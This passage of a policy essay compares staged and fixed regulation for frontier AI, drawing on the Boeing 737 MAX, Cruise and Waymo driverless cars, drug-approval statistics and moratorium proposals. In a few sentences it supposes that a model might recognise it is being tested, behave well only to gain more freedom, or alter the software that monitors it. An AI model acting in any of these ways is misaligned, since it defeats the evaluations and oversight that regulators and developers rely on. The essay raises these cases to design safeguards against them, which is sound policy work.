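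An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in October 2019 that MCAS was never evaluated as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents. Information about it was scattered among documents for different specialists. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA engineers did not know Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. The contracts that safety engineers define between modules are meant to catch this sort of change, but they work only if someone reports the change.

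Delegation made the problem easier to miss. The law allows the FAA to appoint a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in this programme, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. Some of those employees knew about the ten-second response. Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to keep pilot training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on training. Better links between documents would not have been enough to prevent this deception.

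The FAA had another chance to act after the first crash. In December 2018, it estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more MAX aircraft might crash over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

### The 2020 reform

American officials grounded the MAX for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares two sensors and activates only once each time they indicate a high angle. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires makers to tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, and about significant changes to one. The FAA may not delegate approval of critical or novel features until it has checked the maker's assumptions about how pilots will respond. It must also approve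 each of the maker's employees who acts on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with them face penalties.

The Act also directs the FAA to evaluate changes from the perspective of the whole aircraft. A reviewer can therefore no longer treat an area as unaffected just because its parts are the same, which was the weakness in the changed-product rule.

Congress soon softened one provision of the Act, which required modern cockpit warnings in new aircraft certified after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX were not yet certified, so Congress exempted them shortly before the deadline and required other safety improvements instead. Delegation also remained a problem. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced, but not eliminated, the opportunities for retaliation against employees who carried out checks for the FAA.

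### Applying this to AI models

Vogtle shows the risk of specifying the method in an AI licence when only the result matters. If Calder's licence specified the exact mixture of training data for Larkspur, every change to the mixture would need an amendment. Vogtle reviews took an average of 164 days in 2013, and at that pace a decision might arrive after training had finished. The licence could instead state how well the model must resist theft and misuse, and let Calder change the data freely. Agreeing on those criteria early would also make the final decision quicker, as it did for both Vogtle reactors.

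AI developers have less need than reactor owners for a guarantee before they start. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the $31 billion spent on Vogtle. A developer can also retrain a model that fails its final tests, so a regulator can leave more questions open, as Britain does.

The history of MCAS suggests that a regulator should watch for changes in how a developer uses a model, even if the model stays the same. Suppose testers clear Larkspur to suggest changes to Calder's software, assuming that an engineer will review each one. Calder later lets Larkspur make the changes itself. The earlier test scores are still correct, but the testers were relying on an engineer to catch Larkspur's mistakes, and now no engineer reviews its changes. Calder should have to report the new permission and have the safety case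 reviewed again.

The American rule against delegating novel features is harder to copy. Most of an airliner is familiar, so the FAA can leave much of the routine checking to the maker and concentrate on what is new. The most important abilities of frontier models are often new, so a regulator that followed the rule strictly could delegate very little. It would need far more technical staff than AI regulators have today, or would have to check only the most dangerous abilities itself.

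Applying the changed-product rule to AI raises a deeper problem, because the rule depends on identifying the areas a change does not affect. An engineer can usually show that a new engine does not affect the radios. Further training alters weights that a model uses for many tasks, so training on coding could also change how it answers questions about biology. Few tests would therefore be safe to skip after retraining, though automated tests cost far less than flight tests.

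Reactor and aircraft engineers can also calculate risks that they could never measure directly. Testing alone would take about three billion failure-free flight hours to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a catastrophe happens less than once in a billion hours. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of parts. If each of two independent sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Nobody can yet do this reliably for two AI filters, because a prompt that gets past one may well get past the other, especially if their training data is similar.

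Decades of operation help engineers check such calculations. The world's power reactors have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years, whereas AI developers often replace a model within months. Aviation also has a long record, yet the assumption that failed on the MAX was about how people would behave under pressure. AI evaluators have to make many more predictions about how the model and its users will behave, with much less experience to guide them.

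## Evidence from driverless cars

The software in a driverless car, like a frontier model, learns much of its behaviour from data, and nobody can list in advance every situation it will meet. California lets companies run these cars in a few conditions at first, then in more as they gain experience.

### California's sequence of permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits in order. The first lets a company test its cars with a safety driver ready to take over, and the second lets it test with nobody at the wheel. The third, for deployment, lets it offer the cars to the public.

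A company that carries passengers also needs authorisation from the California Public Utilities Commission. The company may charge for rides in the Commission's deployment programmes but not in its pilot programmes. To charge for driverless rides, a company must hold the DMV's deployment permit and submit a plan for protecting passengers, according to the Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). The approval covers only the car's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it may drive. To change the hours, area, types of road, speeds or weather, the company must submit a revised plan.

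The DMV proposed stricter rules in 2025 and adopted the final version on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for deployment. For heavy trucks, which California previously barred, each figure is 500,000. The company must also present a safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations. The DMV dropped its plan to require special permits for remote assistants but kept the requirement for remote drivers, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026) notes that the Commission's passenger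 rules stay the same.

The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety, so most of the evidence has to come from the safety case. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that human drivers in four urban areas were involved in 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways. At that rate, a car would have about 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 36 per cent chance of covering that distance without a crash. A company would need about 740,000 miles without such a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its car crashes less often than people do.

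### What happened to Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, applied in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. It could already give free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any time, but it could charge for rides only in limited areas between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

City officials objected. Between 29 May and 31 December 2022, callers to the emergency services had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's. Cruise cars had also blocked buses, obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency and run over a fire hose. The city wanted the Commission to keep paid driverless cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let fleets grow only in steps. It also wanted the public to have 30 days to examine new data on the cars' readiness before any expansion.

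The Commission's staff ruled that these were not proper grounds for a protest, because the procedure did not allow policy objections or attempts to reopen earlier orders. Cruise argued that the cars' technical performance was a matter for the DMV. The staff checked whether Cruise's application was complete and its passenger safety plan reasonable, but did not determine whether the cars were ready for the whole city.

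The California Public Utilities Commission approved Cruise's expansion by three votes to one on 10 August 2023, after two postponements reported by Transport Topics. It also approved a similar application from Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023)). Commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged that the Commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers (California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023)).

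At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped. It then started to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour.

Cruise met state officials the next day and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the company did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, partly because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The company later admitted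 giving a false record to the federal highway safety agency and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

Because the permits came in sequence, the DMV was able to send Cruise back to the first stage without ending its testing. But refusing the August application would not necessarily have prevented the collision. It happened half an hour before Cruise's old paid hours began, when the company could already give free rides. A refusal might have reduced the number of Cruise cars on the road by making them less profitable.

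The August review did not test what a car would do with a person trapped beneath it. Pulling over after a minor collision usually makes sense because it clears the road, so a car could do this correctly many times before it became dangerous. The city had not predicted this failure, but it had warned that the cars behaved badly in unusual situations.

The 2026 rules fill some of these gaps. The DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather its cars drive in, so it has options short of suspension. Local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct the cars to leave within two minutes. Companies must also report system failures, hard braking, stuck cars and miles driven, but the rules don't guarantee that a company will give an honest account of a crash.

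### Waymo's expansion and crash record

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public one city at a time, starting with Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a limited service in Austin in 2024, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Phoenix, Waymo increased its driverless miles from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. It kept its driverless cars off freeways throughout that period. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

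Teoh and two colleagues at the Institute studied crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Driverless car companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. To make the figures comparable, the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 159 of 736 crashes, including 64 that involved Waymo cars driving without a human. They then compared Waymo's crashes over about 50 million miles with police records for human drivers in the same areas.

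| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure is not reliable because it is based on only two Waymo crashes. The overall result is much more reliable, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent fewer crashes. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less common, partly because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The study found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 in 50 million miles, so a system as dangerous as the average driver would have had a one in three chance of having none.

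Waymo's own researchers wrote the latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, which covers 56.7 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) divides crashes into eleven types and compares Waymo's rate for each with a human rate based on police records and mileage data. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same method to all its miles up to June 2026, and reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about three, compared with 58 expected from human drivers).

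The size of the advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure adjusts for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo has 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers by its own method and 76 per cent fewer by that of Teoh and colleagues. Waymo also does better on insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study that found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers.

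Cruise did not publish enough mileage data for the same comparison. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, 38 of them in 2023, but could not calculate a rate. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoided the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across all driverless operators with the mix for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This method cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

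Jang also found that companies had filled in the federal forms differently. For a car with nobody inside to drive it, Waymo recorded the operator as "none" and Cruise recorded a remote operator. A researcher who counted only "none" would get 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. An AI regulator that lets each developer define "incident" for itself could have the same problem.

### States with fewer permits

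Arizona has relied mainly on companies to certify that their own cars meet its requirements, and Texas required no state permit for driverless cars during the years Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo's advantage over human drivers was larger in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but this does not mean that fewer permits made its cars safer. Arizona's records include more minor human crashes because drivers there must report crashes that cause $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California. For injury crashes, Waymo's reductions relative to human drivers were much closer, at 81 per cent in Phoenix and 76 per cent in San Francisco.

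These figures suggest that a careful company can perform well without California's sequence of permits. They cannot show what the sequence adds, because Waymo uses what it learns in one city to improve its cars in others, and Phoenix may have benefited from work that Waymo did to satisfy California. Permits probably matter most for less careful companies, whose mileage data is missing.

Individual crashes do not settle the question either. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver aboard, while the Cruise collision happened in California, which had stricter permit rules. A fair test would compare several companies on similar streets under different rules, with every company reporting its mileage.

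The drawback of California's approach is easier to see, because driverless trucks advanced in Texas while California barred them. Aurora and Kodiak received California's first truck testing permits in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to overturn the new rules (Popa 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). If a company ran ten trucks and each drove 100,000 miles a year, the two testing phases would together take a year. That delay could save lives if testing exposed a dangerous fault, but it could lead to more deaths if the trucks were already safer than human drivers.

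### Operating limits for cars and AI models

Staging works for cars partly because each car is in one place at a time. A company can program it to stay inside a boundary on a map, and people on the street can see if it leaves. Limits on the number of cars and miles reduce the harm a fault can do before somebody discovers it. Human drivers on the same streets provide a standard for comparison. Adding one condition at a time, such as rain or faster roads, makes it easier to find the cause of any rise in crashes.

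A general-purpose model can work for millions of people in different places at once. Developers already limit some abilities to approved users, but a closer equivalent to a car's operating conditions would also limit what the model can reach and do:

| Limit on a car | Nearest equivalent for a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Computers, tools and data it can reach | People can use its answers anywhere |
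| Speed | Actions it can take before a person reviews them | Reviewers may approve actions without checking |
| Weather and road type | Tasks it may perform | Users can disguise a forbidden task |
| Fleet size | Copies that can run at once | A thief with the weights can run more |

Suppose Calder first lets 20 copies of Larkspur suggest changes to one internal program, with an engineer approving each change. After 30,000 independent changes without a serious fault, Calder can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious faults is below about one in 10,000. It could then let Larkspur change the same program without approval, still using 20 copies. If faults became more common, the lack of review would be the likely cause. Calder would add more copies or let Larkspur work on other programs only after another trial.

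This approach suits assessing the risk of accidents in a defined job. As with drug trials, it reveals much less about users who want to cause harm. A model might also behave well only to gain more freedom. Like staged access, the approach depends on Calder keeping control of the weights.

Outsiders would also find it harder to notice a violation. The Cruise collision happened on a public street, and another agency told the DMV what the company had left out. If Larkspur exceeded its permissions inside Calder, the only record might be in Calder's own logs. A regulator would need to receive those logs automatically, or have an inspector who could read them without Calder choosing which parts to show.

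## Staged rules compared with fixed rules

A driverless car company in California needs a new permit for each stage, but its cars must obey the same speed limits at every stage. Legislators can also combine staged and fixed rules for frontier AI, and they have to decide how much to regulate with each. A fixed rule might ban some conduct, set a numerical limit, or impose the same duty on every developer.

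### What each kind of rule does well

Companies like to know the rules before they invest. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that drug companies want firm rules because trials are expensive and can take many years, while the FDA wants flexibility. A fixed rule would let Calder know the requirements while it planned Larkspur. Under staged rules, Calder would know where the gates were but might not know what evidence would satisfy the regulator at the last one. Stern's work on medical devices suggests that a regulator can remove much of this uncertainty by publishing its criteria early. Fixed rules can also change, as when EU legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties six days before the deadline.

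Staged rules usually address a model's new ability faster than fixed rules do, because the heavier duties are already law and a test result brings them into force. A fixed ban is faster still if it already covers the danger, since nobody has to run a test first. If the ban's drafters did not foresee the danger, though, developers can carry on until the legislature acts.

Each gate also gives companies an official to pressure. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), from the American free-market foundation FEE, argues that pressure on drug regulators makes them too strict, because newspapers write about people killed by a bad drug, while patients who died waiting for a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". An AI regulator might face the opposite pressure, because a company with a finished model can say what each week of delay costs, while the future victims of a cyberattack don't yet know they will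 be victims. Under a fixed rule, the company would have to persuade a legislature instead, usually in public.

Specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles, as Schuett and colleagues note, and most fixed rules are specific. An inspector can more easily check whether Calder published a model's weights than whether its safety case is sound. But even a simple rule is hard to enforce if nobody can see violations. A company could break a training ban in a secret data centre, for example.

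Measurement errors can affect both staged and fixed rules. If a test at one milestone misses a danger, a test at the next may find it, unless both fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising that it is being tested. A fixed compute threshold set at the wrong level stays wrong until legislators change it. A ban on conduct avoids the problem because nobody has to measure how dangerous the model is.

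### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a regulator thinks a new model is harmful with probability 10 per cent. Full release of a harmful model costs society 100 and brings no benefit, while a safe model is worth 20. Immediate release is therefore worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 18 − 10 = 8

and a ban is worth zero.

The regulator could also require a pilot with a small group of users. The delay costs 1, and the pilot exposes people to 5 per cent of the harm, which costs 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average. If the pilot detects a harmful model with probability *d* and never rejects a safe one, staging is worth

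18 − 1 − 0.5 − 10(1 − *d*) = 6.5 + 10*d*

This is more than 8 when *d* exceeds 15 per cent, so even a poor test can justify a short delay. A pilot that detects 80 per cent of harmful models is worth 14.5.

Real pilots can cost more than this and can reject safe models. If the delay costs *c* and the pilot rejects a safe model with probability *f*, false alarms cost 18*f* on average, and staging beats immediate release when

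*d* > (*c* + 0.5 + 18*f*) / 10

| Cost of delay | No false alarms | 10% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 33% | 51% |
| 3 | 35% | 53% | 71% |
| 5 | 55% | 73% | 91% |

False alarms lose a lot of benefit because nine models in ten are safe. Delay can also lose more than it first appears to. If a model's benefit of 18 came evenly over five months, roughly the time from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, a two-month pilot would lose two fifths of it, or 7.2, and would have to detect 77 per cent of harmful models to be worthwhile. If the loss of benefit from delay were more than 9.5, even a perfect pilot would be worse than immediate release.

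When the possible harm is more severe, the alternative to a pilot is a ban rather than immediate release. If a harmful release causes 1,000 of harm, immediate release is worth 18 − 100 = −82. The pilot now causes an expected harm of 5, so staging is worth 18 − 1 − 5 − 100(1 − *d*), which beats a ban only if *d* exceeds 88 per cent. Once the harm is above 3,400, the expected harm during the pilot exceeds the 17 that staging would otherwise be worth, and a ban is better even if the pilot detects every harmful model. Testers could raise that limit by isolating the model. If the pilot exposed people to 0.5 per cent of the harm instead of 5 per cent, the limit would be 34,000.

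The 10 per cent figure is a guess. If it were 20 per cent, immediate release at a harm of 100 would be worth −4, and the original pilot would be better than a ban if *d* exceeded 30 per cent. The value of *d* also depends on the type of danger, and would usually be much lower for misuse than for accidents.

### How strict a test should be

Drug regulators face a similar choice when they decide how strong the evidence from a trial must be. By convention, a trial succeeds only if an ineffective drug would have had at most a 2.5 per cent chance of producing such a good result. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* whether one standard suits every disease. They assigned one value to the harm of approving an ineffective drug with side effects and another to the harm of rejecting an effective drug, then looked for the standard with the lowest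 expected harm. For pancreatic cancer they would allow a 23.9 to 27.8 per cent chance of approving an ineffective drug, and for prostate cancer only 1.2 to 1.5 per cent.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of this analysis, shows where the difference comes from. It scores the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, based on deaths and disability among the people who have it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05, and the side effects of medical treatment 0.07. Rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as harmful as approving a bad one, while for prostate cancer approving a bad one is slightly worse. The paper also counts the harm to patients who take a useless drug during the trial and to those who wait for a good one, so a larger trial is not always better.

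Their formula for the passing mark can be written as

passing mark = *S*/2 + ln(*r*)/*S*

The mark is the number of standard errors (a measure of chance variation) above the average result for an ineffective drug. *S* is the distance between the average results for effective and ineffective drugs. *r* is the harm from a wrong approval times the probability that a drug is ineffective, divided by the harm from a wrong rejection times the probability that it is effective. When *r* is 1, the mark is halfway between the two averages. For pancreatic cancer, *S* is about 2.83 and *r* about 0.1, so the mark is 1.42 − 0.82 = 0.6. An ineffective drug would exceed that more than a quarter of the time.

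For AI, a harmful model takes the place of the ineffective drug, and a wrong approval may be by far the worse mistake. With *S* at 3, the formula gives these results:

| Wrong approval compared with wrong rejection (*r*) | Passing mark | Harmful models that pass | Safe models that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 10 times as costly | 2.27 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 100 times | 3.04 | 0.12% | 51% |
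| 1,000 times | 3.80 | 0.007% | 79% |

Severe harm justifies a stricter pass mark, but if the test is weak, most safe models will fail too, and the rule will be close to a ban. Four times as many independent trials would avoid this by doubling *S* to 6, so that only about 3 per cent of safe models would fail at *r* = 1,000. More trials would not help if the model recognised all of them as tests.

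The answer also depends heavily on what share of products the regulator expects to be good. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that half of new drugs work. When they raised this to 60 per cent for pancreatic cancer, the allowed chance of passing an ineffective drug rose from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent. The FDA can estimate the share from decades of trials. An AI regulator has no comparable record, so it could not use the formula to calculate one correct standard, but it could use it to see how its assumptions affect the standard.

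### The case for a moratorium

Some critics think staged rules will come too late or give way under pressure. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces a joint statement of 29 September calling for an immediate worldwide halt to the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI. More than 60 organisations and experts signed it, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) now rather than wait for another warning shot. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *‘State of emergency’*, reports a similar view from Montreal researcher David Krueger, who says slowing down will not be enough.

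Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, used to favour narrow technical rules. He now says companies blocked such rules for years and governments need "a more blunt intervention", according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026). He wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to their models and develop narrow ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They could use the time to make models more secure and help repair critical infrastructure.

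These critics have good reason to distrust gates. Anthropic loosened its own safety policy, and the FDA gave some cancer drugs regular approval without proof that patients lived longer or better. A company can argue at every gate that its model is an exception, and officials have to win that argument each time. A moratorium requires only one decision, although the government must then keep to it.

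Enforcement is the main difficulty. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied to Hendrycks that a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". A ban would need less surveillance than that at first, because the largest training runs need huge data centres. But if efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, after two years a developer could match a $140 million run for about $4 million. Officials would have to monitor many more computers each year, unless the ban also slowed the research that makes training more efficient.

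A worldwide moratorium also needs a treaty. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

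The September statement would end the moratorium once governments had met five conditions. One is independent certification of each advanced model before release, with working containment and shutdown mechanisms, and another is disclosure by companies of serious incidents and failed tests. Both are parts of a strict staged regime, so the signatories and supporters of gates disagree mainly about what developers may do while regulators are still building the gates.

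### Whether gates protect large firms

Other critics fear that staged rules will leave the market to the companies already in it. If each of Larkspur's three gates required a $3 million test, the total of $9 million would add about 6 per cent to the cost of a $140 million training run and 64 per cent to a $14 million one. Delay also hurts newcomers more, because an established company can sell its previous model while it waits, but a startup may have nothing to sell.

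Carpenter and Ezell give this fear some support. They suggest that approval regulation may work only in an industry with fairly few firms, because officials have to know who the firms are and watch what they test. They also point out that its main cost is the experiments done before the decision. A regulator that made testing expensive could therefore create the concentrated industry that approval regulation may need. A good reputation with the regulator can also improve a drug company's chance of approval and shorten its wait, an advantage that a new AI company would lack.

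Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by regulating only the largest developers. They warn that an outdated model threshold can cover so many companies that it slows innovation and distracts officials from the most serious risks. Regulating uses instead of models would not necessarily be cheaper, because customers who face high compliance costs may stop buying, which also hurts developers.

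Exempting small firms will become riskier as the cost of developing AI falls. A regulator could instead pay for and run the expensive tests itself, so that a small developer with a dangerous model would face the same standard as a large one. Testing for only one or two dangers would also burden a startup much less than certifying a model as safe in general.

### Putting resilience first

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think the debate focuses too much on the models. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so they would use many defences, centred on societal resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They accept that slowing down can provide more time but criticise people who treat it as the main defence. They also criticise people who want to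 preserve existing institutions for their own sake, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

Resilience reduces the harm itself. In the numerical example, if better hospital security and disease monitoring cut the damage done by a harmful release from 100 to 50, immediate release would be worth 13 instead of 8. The pilot would then have to detect 25 per cent of harmful models to be worthwhile, up from 15. Resilience also helps against stolen models, foreign models and published weights, which a national gate may never cover.

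Kapoor and colleagues also want institutions to work faster. If AI discovers more drugs but clinical trials still take years, they would ask how to make the trials faster and more efficient. For AI, this means reducing the harm from delay, which would make pilots worthwhile even if the tests were weaker.

They call resilience the most neglected defence, and it is certainly behind in some places. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that operators of US critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. But the OpenAI Foundation has now committed $25 billion to societal resilience, as Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* Even with more money, a hospital may need years to replace old computers, while models improve greatly within months. Resilience would also help little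 against a harm from which society could not recover. The need for resilience is a good reason to spend more on defence, but a weak reason to give up gates for the most dangerous models.

### A few prohibitions inside a staged regime

Some proposals keep the gates and add a few absolute limits. The September statement would permanently prohibit systems with capabilities that people cannot reliably control, including self-improvement that could outpace containment. Nuclear rules already mix the two approaches. Part 53 lets a company argue for its own reactor design but sets a fixed limit on the radiation dose at the site boundary after certain accidents.

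A prohibition is most useful where the possible harm is so large that even a pilot would be too dangerous, as it was above 3,400 in the example. An inspector should also be able to recognise a violation without measuring how dangerous the model is. A rule that Calder may not let Larkspur change the software that monitors it would meet this second condition, because the inspector could check the permissions and logs. So would a rule against hiding a failed test from the regulator.

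To apply the statement's prohibition, officials would need forecasts and evaluations to decide whether a model's self-improvement could outrun containment, so the prohibition would in practice require an evaluation gate, as staged rules do. SB 27's waiting period targets the danger less precisely but is easier to apply, because it does not depend on test results.

Absolute bans can also block useful safety research, such as letting a model attack its monitor inside a closed test environment to find weaknesses. A legislature could write an exception for such experiments into the law, but if officials had to approve each one, companies would again have someone to lobby. The list of prohibitions should therefore be short, and only the legislature should be able to remove one.

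### Disagreements about facts and values

Many of these disputes are about facts. Two people may agree on every cost in the numerical example but disagree about how well the pilot works. If one thinks it detects 10 per cent of harmful models and the other thinks it detects 80 per cent, the first will prefer immediate release and the second will prefer the pilot. Researchers could narrow that gap by planting known faults in models and counting how many the pilots detect. It is also a factual question how much testing costs a startup and whether officials can find hidden training runs.

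The future speed of AI research is uncertain. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by employees of AI companies, says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers rejected. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models. If the agents begin to succeed, the case for limiting the pace of development will be stronger.

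Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose two people agree on what a harmful release would do, and agree that a pilot would detect half of harmful models. If one values the damage at 100, the pilot is worth 11.5 and is the best choice, but if the other values it at 1,000, the pilot is worth −38 and a ban is better. They may differ in how they weigh a small chance of disaster against treatments that a new model could help find for people who are ill now.

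When nobody can estimate the probability of harm, supporters of a moratorium would make developers wait for evidence of safety. Winter and Bullock would avoid heavy rules until the need is clear, partly because they fear strict rules would drive development to countries with less oversight. Where to place the burden of proof depends partly on whether companies would in fact move, and partly on a value judgment about who should bear the risk while the probability of harm is unknown.

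People also disagree about who should decide. The digital rights group Fight for the Future takes the companies' warnings seriously but says in its *Statement* (2026) that the public cannot trust the companies to regulate themselves. For drugs, Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients, doctors, companies and others advise on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, while FDA officials alone decide. An AI regulator could set up a similar board, but it would need to include people who never use the models, because a cyberattack or an epidemic could harm them too.
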